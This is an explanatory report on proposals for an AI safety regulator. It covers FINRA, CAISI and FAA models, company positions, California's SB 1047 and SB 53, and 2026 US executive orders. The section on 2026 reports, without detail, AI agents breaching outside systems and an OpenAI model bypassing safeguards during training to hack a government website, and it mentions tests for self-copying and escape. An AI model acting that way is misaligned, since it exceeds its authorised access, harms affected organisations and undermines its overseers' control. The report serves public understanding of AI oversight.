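# How AI companies, governments and the public responded to proposals for an AI safety regulator

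## What would an AI safety regulator do, and what forms have been proposed?

An AI safety regulator is a standing body, public or industry-run, that sets safety rules for advanced AI models and checks whether developers follow them. Politicians, researchers and AI companies have repeatedly proposed such bodies since 2023. As of late November 2026, the United States had no federal regulator with legal authority over new models. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who surveyed the field that month, found that the administration had relied largely on voluntary safeguards and that several bipartisan bills that would require audits and testing had yet to become law. A few states have passed narrower laws, including California, whose law took effect in January 2026.

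Any AI safety regulator has to choose which models to cover, find out what they can do, and decide what happens when one looks dangerous. The proposals differ mainly over who tests the models, who pays for the testing, whether a company may refuse it, and whether anyone can stop a release.

### The main terms

A frontier model is one of the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because those models keep changing, a rule needs a test for which ones it covers. California's law sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to use scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. A company can estimate computing power before training starts, so it knows early whether the law applies. Benchmarks can be run only once the model exists,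 but they measure ability directly and would identify a dangerous model even if it was trained with little computing power.

Pre-release review means that someone outside the company tests a model before its release, with or without the power to veto it. In May 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a federal review of new models, but Hatheway (2026) noted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the review would not necessarily have kept any of them from the public. Blocking power is the legal authority to stop a model's release or continued use. If a regulator has only this power, a company may go ahead until the regulator objects. Licensing is stricter because a company may not build or release a covered model without official permission, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays releases.

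An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or change it. A regulator that discovers a problem after release can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers, but it cannot do this for copies on other people's machines, which the developer has no way to recall.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws. It comes up in American debates because a new federal regulator could either add to the state laws or replace them, and companies that accept federal rules often want those rules to replace the state laws.

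Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it oversees rather than the public. It can develop slowly, as officials come to depend on the industry for information and for their next job. In AI, critics' more common worry is that the safety rules themselves would entrench the largest companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explained in July 2026 that the biggest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

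### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The laboratories' own agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) then entered outside systems in a series of cases. Rogue agents breached companies during the summer, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. OpenAI and Anthropic models were also involved in security incidents during testing, which put pressure on governments to regulate, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (AFP, 24 October). In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed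 safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened while the companies were training or testing their models. A review that begins when a company is ready to release a model could easily come too late for such cases. That is a reason to give a regulator access to models in internal use as well. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends such access.

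### Four existing patterns

People who design AI regulators mostly borrow from existing institutions. The table describes how those institutions work today in their own fields.

| Pattern | Who tests | Who pays | Is review compulsory? | Who can block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying agency (aviation, drugs) | Mostly the manufacturer, under agency rules; agency staff check the results | Taxpayers and, for drugs especially, the companies through fees | Yes, before the product enters service or goes on sale | The agency |
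| Self-regulatory organisation (FINRA) | The organisation's examiners, who inspect firms' conduct | Member firms, through fees | Yes; brokers who deal with the public must join | The organisation can suspend or expel a firm; the firm can appeal to the SEC and the courts |
| Government testing office (CAISI, UK AI Security Institute) | Government staff | Taxpayers | No | The office cannot; the company decides |
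| International inspectorate (IAEA) | Inspectors who verify what states declare | Member states | Yes, for states that have accepted it by treaty | The inspectorate cannot; it reports violations to the UN Security Council |

### A federal agency that certifies products

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which requirements apply. The manufacturer then does most of the testing and analysis, and the agency reviews the results and does some checks itself. The FAA can also ground an aircraft type already in service. Similarly, a drug company runs clinical trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets, FDA staff examine the data, and the company may not sell the drug without approval.

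So even the strictest of the four patterns leaves most of the testing to the company. The agency decides what counts as adequate evidence and can refuse approval. How well this works depends on how closely the agency checks the company's work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for leaving too much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

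Certification also requires the agency to know what counts as a pass, which is the harder problem for AI. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them, and test results often omit their uncertainty. Developers also keep changing models after testing. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. Speed is another difficulty. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug application within ten months of filing, whereas the review in Hassabis's plan would start up to 30 days before release.

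### An industry-funded body: how FINRA works

A self-regulatory organisation is funded by an industry and writes and enforces rules for it, under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private not-for-profit corporation, does this for US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The arrangement dates from the 1930s. FINRA (2023) told a House committee that Congress, after creating the SEC, chose to build on existing self-regulation rather than rely on federal supervision alone.

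FINRA's authority comes from its registration with the SEC. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires the SEC to publish a would-be regulator's application and let interested people comment on it. Federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. At the end of 2024, FINRA oversaw 3,249 firms and 634,508 individual representatives, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*.

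FINRA drafts its own rules, but SEC staff check whether each proposed rule is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act and then approve or disapprove it, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals against FINRA's disciplinary decisions. Those appeals can go on to the federal courts. Richard Ketchum (2015), then FINRA's chief executive, described these powers to Congress and added that public members hold a majority on FINRA's board. Those members cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, according to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024).

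FINRA takes no taxpayer money, as its *Financial Reports and Policies* page explains. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* projects operating revenue of $1,623 million. About two thirds of it, $1,089 million, comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's gross revenue, trading volume and number of representatives. User fees, such as those for registration and qualification exams, bring in $420 million, and contract work for exchanges and other regulators brings in $114 million. FINRA leaves fines out of the budget. It sets no minimum for them, and its board or the board's finance committee must approve every use of the money. FINRA clearly keeps fines separate because a regulator that needed them to pay its staff would have a reason to go looking for violations.

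It is hard to judge from outside how well the SEC supervises FINRA. GAO counted 21 SEC inspections of FINRA's programmes begun in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. In fiscal year 2023, no finding from an SEC inspection or examination met the significance threshold the SEC uses in tracking whether FINRA fixes serious problems on time. That could mean that FINRA is well run or that the inspections are lenient, and GAO left out the details because the SEC deemed them sensitive. The Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* calls FINRA largely unaccountable to the industry or the public and argues that its rules played a key role in the decline of small brokers, an effect close to what start-ups fear from an AI regulator.

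The pattern would need changes to fit AI. FINRA polices how firms behave and does not certify the securities they sell, so testing products before release would be a new job for such a body. FINRA also spreads its costs over more than 3,000 firms. A frontier AI body might have half a dozen large payers, and if membership were voluntary, any of them could put pressure on it by threatening to leave. Nguyen and colleagues consider the closest parallel to be credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers whose debt they rate and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They add that no FINRA examination has produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, whereas tests of frontier models quickly would.

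### Government testing offices

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its change to CAISI in 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

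Under agreements with CAISI, developers hand over models before release, and government evaluators test them for dangerous capabilities. Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards so that testers can see what a model is able to do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the office's own description, names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the office concentrates on. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, and announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

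The developer may then do as it likes with the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. When the Commerce Department blocked access to two Anthropic models in summer 2026, it used export controls, and CAISI played only a peripheral part. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a framework for testing models, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document. The framework, which Stanciuc reported covers hacking capabilities, is also voluntary.

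CAISI is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 because it included half of a two-year loan. It put the British figure at almost six times that, so the two estimates roughly agree. FINRA's operating expenses are more than a hundred times CAISI's allocation. The Associated Press also found that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

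The UK AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023, describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's founding document for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two reasons for having the state test AI systems: developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and only governments hold the sensitive knowledge that national security tests require. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and The Star reported that its findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, The Straits Times reported.

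More money has not given the institute more legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that it cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. They think its access to models is under threat.

### An international inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state that has accepted its safeguards declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors visit, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. The agency cannot shut down a reactor. If its board finds that a state has broken its obligations, the board reports this to the UN Security Council, and governments decide on any penalty.

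The AI version circulating in 2026 differs quite a lot from this. Axios describes a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. The forum's leverage would come from what the United States can withhold, so it would weaken if other countries had comparable models. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them, whereas nuclear material is scarce and inspectors can weigh it.

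### Mixed forms

Some proposals combine these patterns. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would require frontier developers to hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate, though the draft does not seem to force the company to follow their advice. Nguyen and colleagues propose that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for writing the standards, that industry pay for shared testing tools, and that public-interest institutions run the evaluations.

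Independent evaluators, who test a developer's models or audit its safety practices from outside the company, already do some of this work, and they also depend on the developers. Hatheway reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has pre-release access at OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from laboratories it works with, while organisations without such relationships often cannot get full access to the models.

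## How did companies react to the first proposals, from 2023 to 2025?

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, a US Senate judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on how to oversee AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the senators that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to plead for regulation, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing.

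### Altman and IBM at the same table

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would write if it were up to them. Altman wanted an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would then audit whether it met the standards.

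Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that he preferred to go by capability, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would stay below the licensing threshold. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and not for the models of 2023.

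Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with such an agency. Altman answered that it could slow American industry enough for China to move ahead, and that it could impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Opponents of regulation used both arguments over the next two years, and Altman repeated the first.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, sat beside him and gave a different answer. IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, in which Congress sets rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the underlying technology. A system that screens job applicants, for example, would face the same rules whichever model it ran on. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess the impact of those uses and tell people when they were dealing with a machine.

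When Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. She later told Senator Christopher Coons that existing regulators had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not delay action on present harms. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Hirono said it was also hard to sort tools by their use, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

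Later in the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Montgomery whether she could imagine a need for a nimble, specialised agency, and she said "absolutely". IBM's opposition to a new agency was therefore softer than the exchange with Graham suggested. But Montgomery continued to talk about regulating uses of AI, and she never endorsed Altman's idea of licensing models.

The third witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, wanted a safety review like the FDA's and an agency that could recall products. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules could keep small companies out while changing little about how large ones behaved. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that a new agency without scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' scientists.

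### Microsoft asks for licences, Google for existing regulators

Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published *Governing AI*, a blueprint that endorsed Altman's call and set it out in more detail. Microsoft divided the industry into layers. It thought existing law was mostly enough for applications, such as a bank's lending software, but it wanted a new regulator and a licence requirement for the most capable models. A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, let internal and external experts test the model, and keep monitoring it after release.

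Microsoft also wanted the data centres that train and run these models to need a licence. Operators would have to meet security standards and, for sensitive uses, know who their customers were, much as banks must check account holders under money-laundering rules. They might also report unusually large uses of computing power to the regulator. Microsoft argued that data centres are an effective point of control because the most capable models depend on huge amounts of computing power and specialised chips.

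Microsoft's blueprint would have prevented companies from releasing open-weight frontier models. If a frontier model may run only in a licensed data centre, its developer can't publish the parameters for anyone to run at home. Small open projects would have been unaffected, because Microsoft said it wanted to regulate only the small number of models at the frontier and not the wider ecosystem.

Microsoft continued to support the idea at least through 2023. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework with an independent oversight body and licences for advanced models. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* that the framework included many principles the company favoured, though he hoped the senators would make more room for AI's opportunities.

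The Commerce Department had meanwhile asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Its telecommunications office announced in June that it had received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). OpenAI and Microsoft favoured a new national agency that would issue licences, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*, while Google and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, wanted to rely on existing regulators and rules. Anthropic's position was between these two. It asked the government to require outside testing before release and to have developers register large training runs, but it emphasised better tests more than a new agency.

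Google's comment proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement instead of a "Department of AI", as Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* reported. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would be the hub and supply expertise to the regulators of finance, health care and other fields. Google argued that those regulators know their industries and can adapt rules to each setting, which a new agency regulating the models themselves could not do. This argument works well for a model that helps approve loans, but less well for one that can help someone build a weapon, because that danger isn't specific to any industry and exists before anyone puts the model into a product. The Washington Examiner also pointed out that NIST has no enforcement power.

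OpenAI's position was also more complicated than Altman's testimony suggested, because the company asked for strict rules in the future while resisting milder ones that would apply soon. In late May 2023, its leaders called for an international body that could require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment, PYMNTS reported. Yet OpenAI also lobbied European officials that year to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless somebody adapted them for particular uses, which was close to what IBM had told the Senate. The two positions can be consistent, since Altman wanted licences for later and stronger models than GPT-4.

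### The objection from open-source developers and investors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent opponent of creating an AI safety regulator. He argued that premature regulation would entrench large technology companies and stifle competition, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He thought the calls for regulation came from companies that believed only they could be trusted to build AI safely, an attitude he called incredibly arrogant. Meta was publishing the parameters of its Llama models, and LeCun argued that open models were the better protection against a few companies controlling the technology.

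In a post later in 2023, LeCun went further, accusing Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying on a massive scale and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism quoted him. But the three did not share the same position on regulation. Hassabis's company had just told the Commerce Department that it did not want a new agency.

Investors made the same accusation. According to Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Bill Gurley told a conference that the established companies were spreading a negative message about open source because they knew it was their biggest threat. Marc Andreessen, of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source. Fortune also cited Altman's promise not to slow down small companies, and noted that venture capitalists might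 profit if the start-ups they fund could challenge the leaders.

None of these critics had evidence of what Altman privately intended, and his capability threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups at first. They had a stronger argument about the proposal's effects, because a successful start-up would eventually cross the threshold and face an agency whose procedures its largest rivals had helped to design. Microsoft had offered to help governments define the threshold and the requirements for a licence. A regulator would need such help because the companies had the expertise, but regulatory capture usually begins with this kind of reliance.

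### California's SB 1047: the original bill

Congress passed none of the licensing proposals, so the first real test came in California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Wiener later added a condition that the training cost more than $100 million. It addressed catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure.

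The original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's technology department. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could not, it would have needed safeguards, a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. Developers would have had to certify their compliance to the division every year, under penalty of perjury. The division would have reviewed the certifications, published summaries, issued guidance and charged the companies fees to cover its costs.

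SB 1047 did not require developers to get a licence, so the division could not have refused permission for a model. Instead, the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules, and a judge could have ordered it to stop. The bill was therefore considerably weaker than what Altman had requested the year before.

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to the new division and to penalties for inadequate precautions when no harm had occurred. It argued that the science of AI safety was very young, so a state office could easily get detailed standards wrong. Anthropic preferred that each company write its own safety plan and face liability if a poor plan led to a catastrophe.

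### What the amendments removed

In August the legislature gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. The amendments deleted the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. The attorney general could still ask a court to halt a dangerous activity, but could no longer seek penalties for careless practices unless they had led to harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, a more familiar legal standard than the "reasonable assurance" in the earlier text. The bill still required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It also kept a Board of Frontier Models, now with nine members, which would update the threshold and issue guidance.

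Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. The Future of Life Institute describes this as cautious support and credits Anthropic with shaping the final text.

OpenAI opposed the amended bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should make any rules that affected national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. He also thought it made little sense to wait for Congress, which had passed nothing. That summer OpenAI endorsed a federal bill that would have given the government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, a legal basis to develop voluntary standards. So by 2024 the company had already moved some way from supporting compulsory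 licences.

Google argued that SB 1047 would burden developers and stifle innovation, and that state oversight could fragment regulation. Meta lobbied against pre-deployment risk assessments and licensing, which it considered too broad, according to the Future of Life Institute. The complaint about licensing is odd, because no version of the bill required a licence. Meta made a better argument that developers might stop publishing their models' parameters if they could be held liable for copies modified by strangers. Wiener had tried to address this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on modifying a model responsible for the result. The original developer could still be liable for cheaper modifications.

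Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also campaigned against the bill. Its direct duties would not have applied to nearly all the companies they fund, because no ordinary start-up spends $100 million on training one model. Their more serious concern was the bill's indirect effect, because many start-ups build on open models that Meta and others give away.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill. He posted in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, and that he had argued for regulating AI for more than twenty years. Complying would have placed some burden on xAI, but the same duties would have applied to OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

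Opposition from Democrats in Washington probably mattered more to Newsom than any of these company letters. Eight members of Congress from California urged him to veto the bill if it reached him. They argued that it depended on testing standards NIST had not yet written, that it would discourage open-source work, and that it focused on speculative catastrophes and neglected harms already visible. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed.

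### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He gave two main reasons. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that its duties depended on a model's size and not on whether anyone used the model in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked several academics to help develop a different approach.

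Newsom's first reason applies to every threshold based on computing power, but it supports widening a rule at least as well as dropping it. It also can't have been decisive, because exactly one year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His second reason is the argument IBM made at the 2023 hearing, and it has the same weakness. If the danger lies in what a model can do for anyone with access to it, looking at each setting separately will not reveal it.

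### The AI Action Plan and Altman's second testimony

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered his staff to draw up an AI Action Plan. The White House invited companies to send suggestions. OpenAI submitted its suggestions in March, on the same day that Google published a 12-page paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025).

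Meyer (2025) compared the companies' requests in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. OpenAI no longer wanted federal legislation. It proposed a narrow, voluntary arrangement in which the government would test new models and give participating companies government contracts and warnings of security threats. The arrangement would preempt state laws, at a time when more than 700 AI bills were before state legislatures. Meyer observed that most leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for such testing under President Biden. OpenAI was therefore offering little that was new in exchange for a new exemption from state laws.

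Google also asked for preemption, through a "unified national framework" for frontier models that would focus on national security. Consistent with its 2023 filing, it accepted federal regulation of particular applications so long as developers were not responsible for other people's misuse. It also asked that only a company's home government be able to examine its models in depth. Anthropic asked for NIST and the AI Safety Institute to have a strong role in testing models for security risks, at a time when the administration was dismissing staff at both. Microsoft published its views on chip exports but not its full submission, and Meta did not publish its proposals.

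On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a European-style system in which the government must approve AI beforehand, and Altman said it would be disastrous. He favoured a single light federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules.

Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman did not say he was against all regulation, but this was still a reversal. In 2023 he had wanted an agency to decide whether a powerful model could go ahead. At that year's hearing, he mentioned losing ground to China as a risk that a good agency should avoid. In 2025 he and OpenAI treated that risk as a reason to have no approval at all.

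Altman moved away from licensing while OpenAI's models were getting closer to the capabilities he had said should require a licence. His example in 2023 had been the creation of new biological agents. In a February 2025 safety report, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. That is a lower bar than creating new ones. Altman's change could be defended on the grounds that he had always meant licences for later systems, but this is hard to accept when the models were already so close to giving novices such help.

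### SB 53: disclosure without approval

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. No official has to approve a model, and the legislature dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill. The duties that survived from SB 1047 mainly require companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing.

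Anthropic endorsed the bill and called its approach "trust but verify". It said it would still prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state rules, but that AI was developing too fast to wait for one. Earlier in 2025, Amodei had opposed a federal attempt to override state AI laws. These positions are compatible, since a company can want a federal law and still object to Congress removing state laws before it has passed one. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless treats Anthropic's statement as a departure from its earlier stance.

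TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed SB 53, arguing that its scope was too broad and that the reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Disclosure does carry that risk, and the final law lets companies black out such details. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI, Meta and xAI took no public position on the bill. While it was pending, however, OpenAI wrote to Newsom, warning that differing state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer. It proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such agreements were voluntary, so a company could have met its legal duties through terms it had negotiated itself.

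### How the positions changed

OpenAI's reversal was the clearest of these years. Microsoft never publicly withdrew its request for licences, and in November 2026 *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) still used Microsoft's 2023 blueprint as the source for the company's position. By then Google and Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Google had proposed a new industry-funded regulator, and Anthropic had proposed a federal agency that could block releases.

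| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal agency to license models above a capability threshold | Opposed SB 1047; backed voluntary federal standards | Voluntary federal testing that overrides state laws; Altman rejected pre-release approval | **Reversal.** Competition with China; the burden of differing state rules |
| Microsoft | New regulator; licences for frontier models and data centres | No prominent part in the dispute over SB 1047 | Published views on chip exports, not its full Action Plan submission | No announced reversal |
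| Google | Existing regulators with help from NIST; no new agency | Opposed SB 1047 | National framework that overrides state laws; its industry group opposed SB 53 | No reversal before 2026. Sector regulators know their fields; state rules fragment the market |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist opposed early regulation | Opposed SB 1047 | Favoured overriding state laws; no public position on SB 53 | No reversal. Harm to innovation and open models |
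| Anthropic | Compulsory outside testing before release; registration of large training runs | Sought removal of SB 1047's state division; cautiously supported the amended bill | Strong government testing role; endorsed SB 53 | **Shift on SB 1047.** The amendments met its main objections |
| xAI | Founded that year; Musk had long favoured regulation | Musk supported SB 1047 | No public position on SB 53 | No announced reversal |

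## Why did the Trump administration consider a regulator and then reject one?

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". But by May 2026 the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

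The administration considered a regulator mainly because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials and business leaders. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched those abilities, so the government could no longer treat the danger as a problem with one company's model.

### The plan to vet models in May

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was weighing an executive order on vetting new models before release. A working group of technology executives and officials would design the process, which might include a formal government review. Some officials wanted the government to get first access to each model without being able to block its release. White House staff had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though an official told Axios that talk of possible orders was speculation.

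The White House's cyber office was also working on a narrower framework. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that, under this framework, the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments wanted to use. This would have worked through government purchasing, so a company whose model failed could presumably still have sold it to other customers.

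CAISI extended its voluntary testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. According to NIST, the new agreements allow tests in classified settings and allow specialists from other agencies to take part. The Commerce Department already had agreements with five of the main American developers while officials argued about who should test frontier models.

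The intelligence agencies also wanted the job. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described heated negotiations in which the Commerce Department tried to keep its lead. The argument against Commerce's CAISI was that its experts might not have access to classified information or the most advanced cybersecurity skills. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos.

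Officials also disagreed about how strict the review should be. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested in mid-May that the government would license models much as the FDA approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media and wrote that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

The order that emerged was much weaker than Hassett's version. Under it, companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support for the order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony when executives were already travelling to Washington to attend. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

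David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until late March, did the most to stop the order. Earlier that week he had reportedly indicated to officials that he would not oppose it, but he then telephoned Trump. According to Politico, as relayed by Kahn, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the signing. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

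An industry source also raised practical objections, telling Axios it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had in finding and fixing security flaws in AI models. The source said it was also unclear whether a company could share a model with allied governments during the 90 days so that they could run their own tests.

### What the June order does

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can request this decision while a model is still in development.

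If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, a company that gives its partners several weeks with a model would have to submit it to the government well before the public launch. News coverage often described the 30 days simply as a review before release.

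The security agencies and the Treasury got most of what they wanted. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the system. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered model.

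Sacks's objection may have shaped the order's text, which addresses it by stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. That statement limits only what the section authorises, so officials kept their powers under other laws, and they used one of them ten days later.

### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

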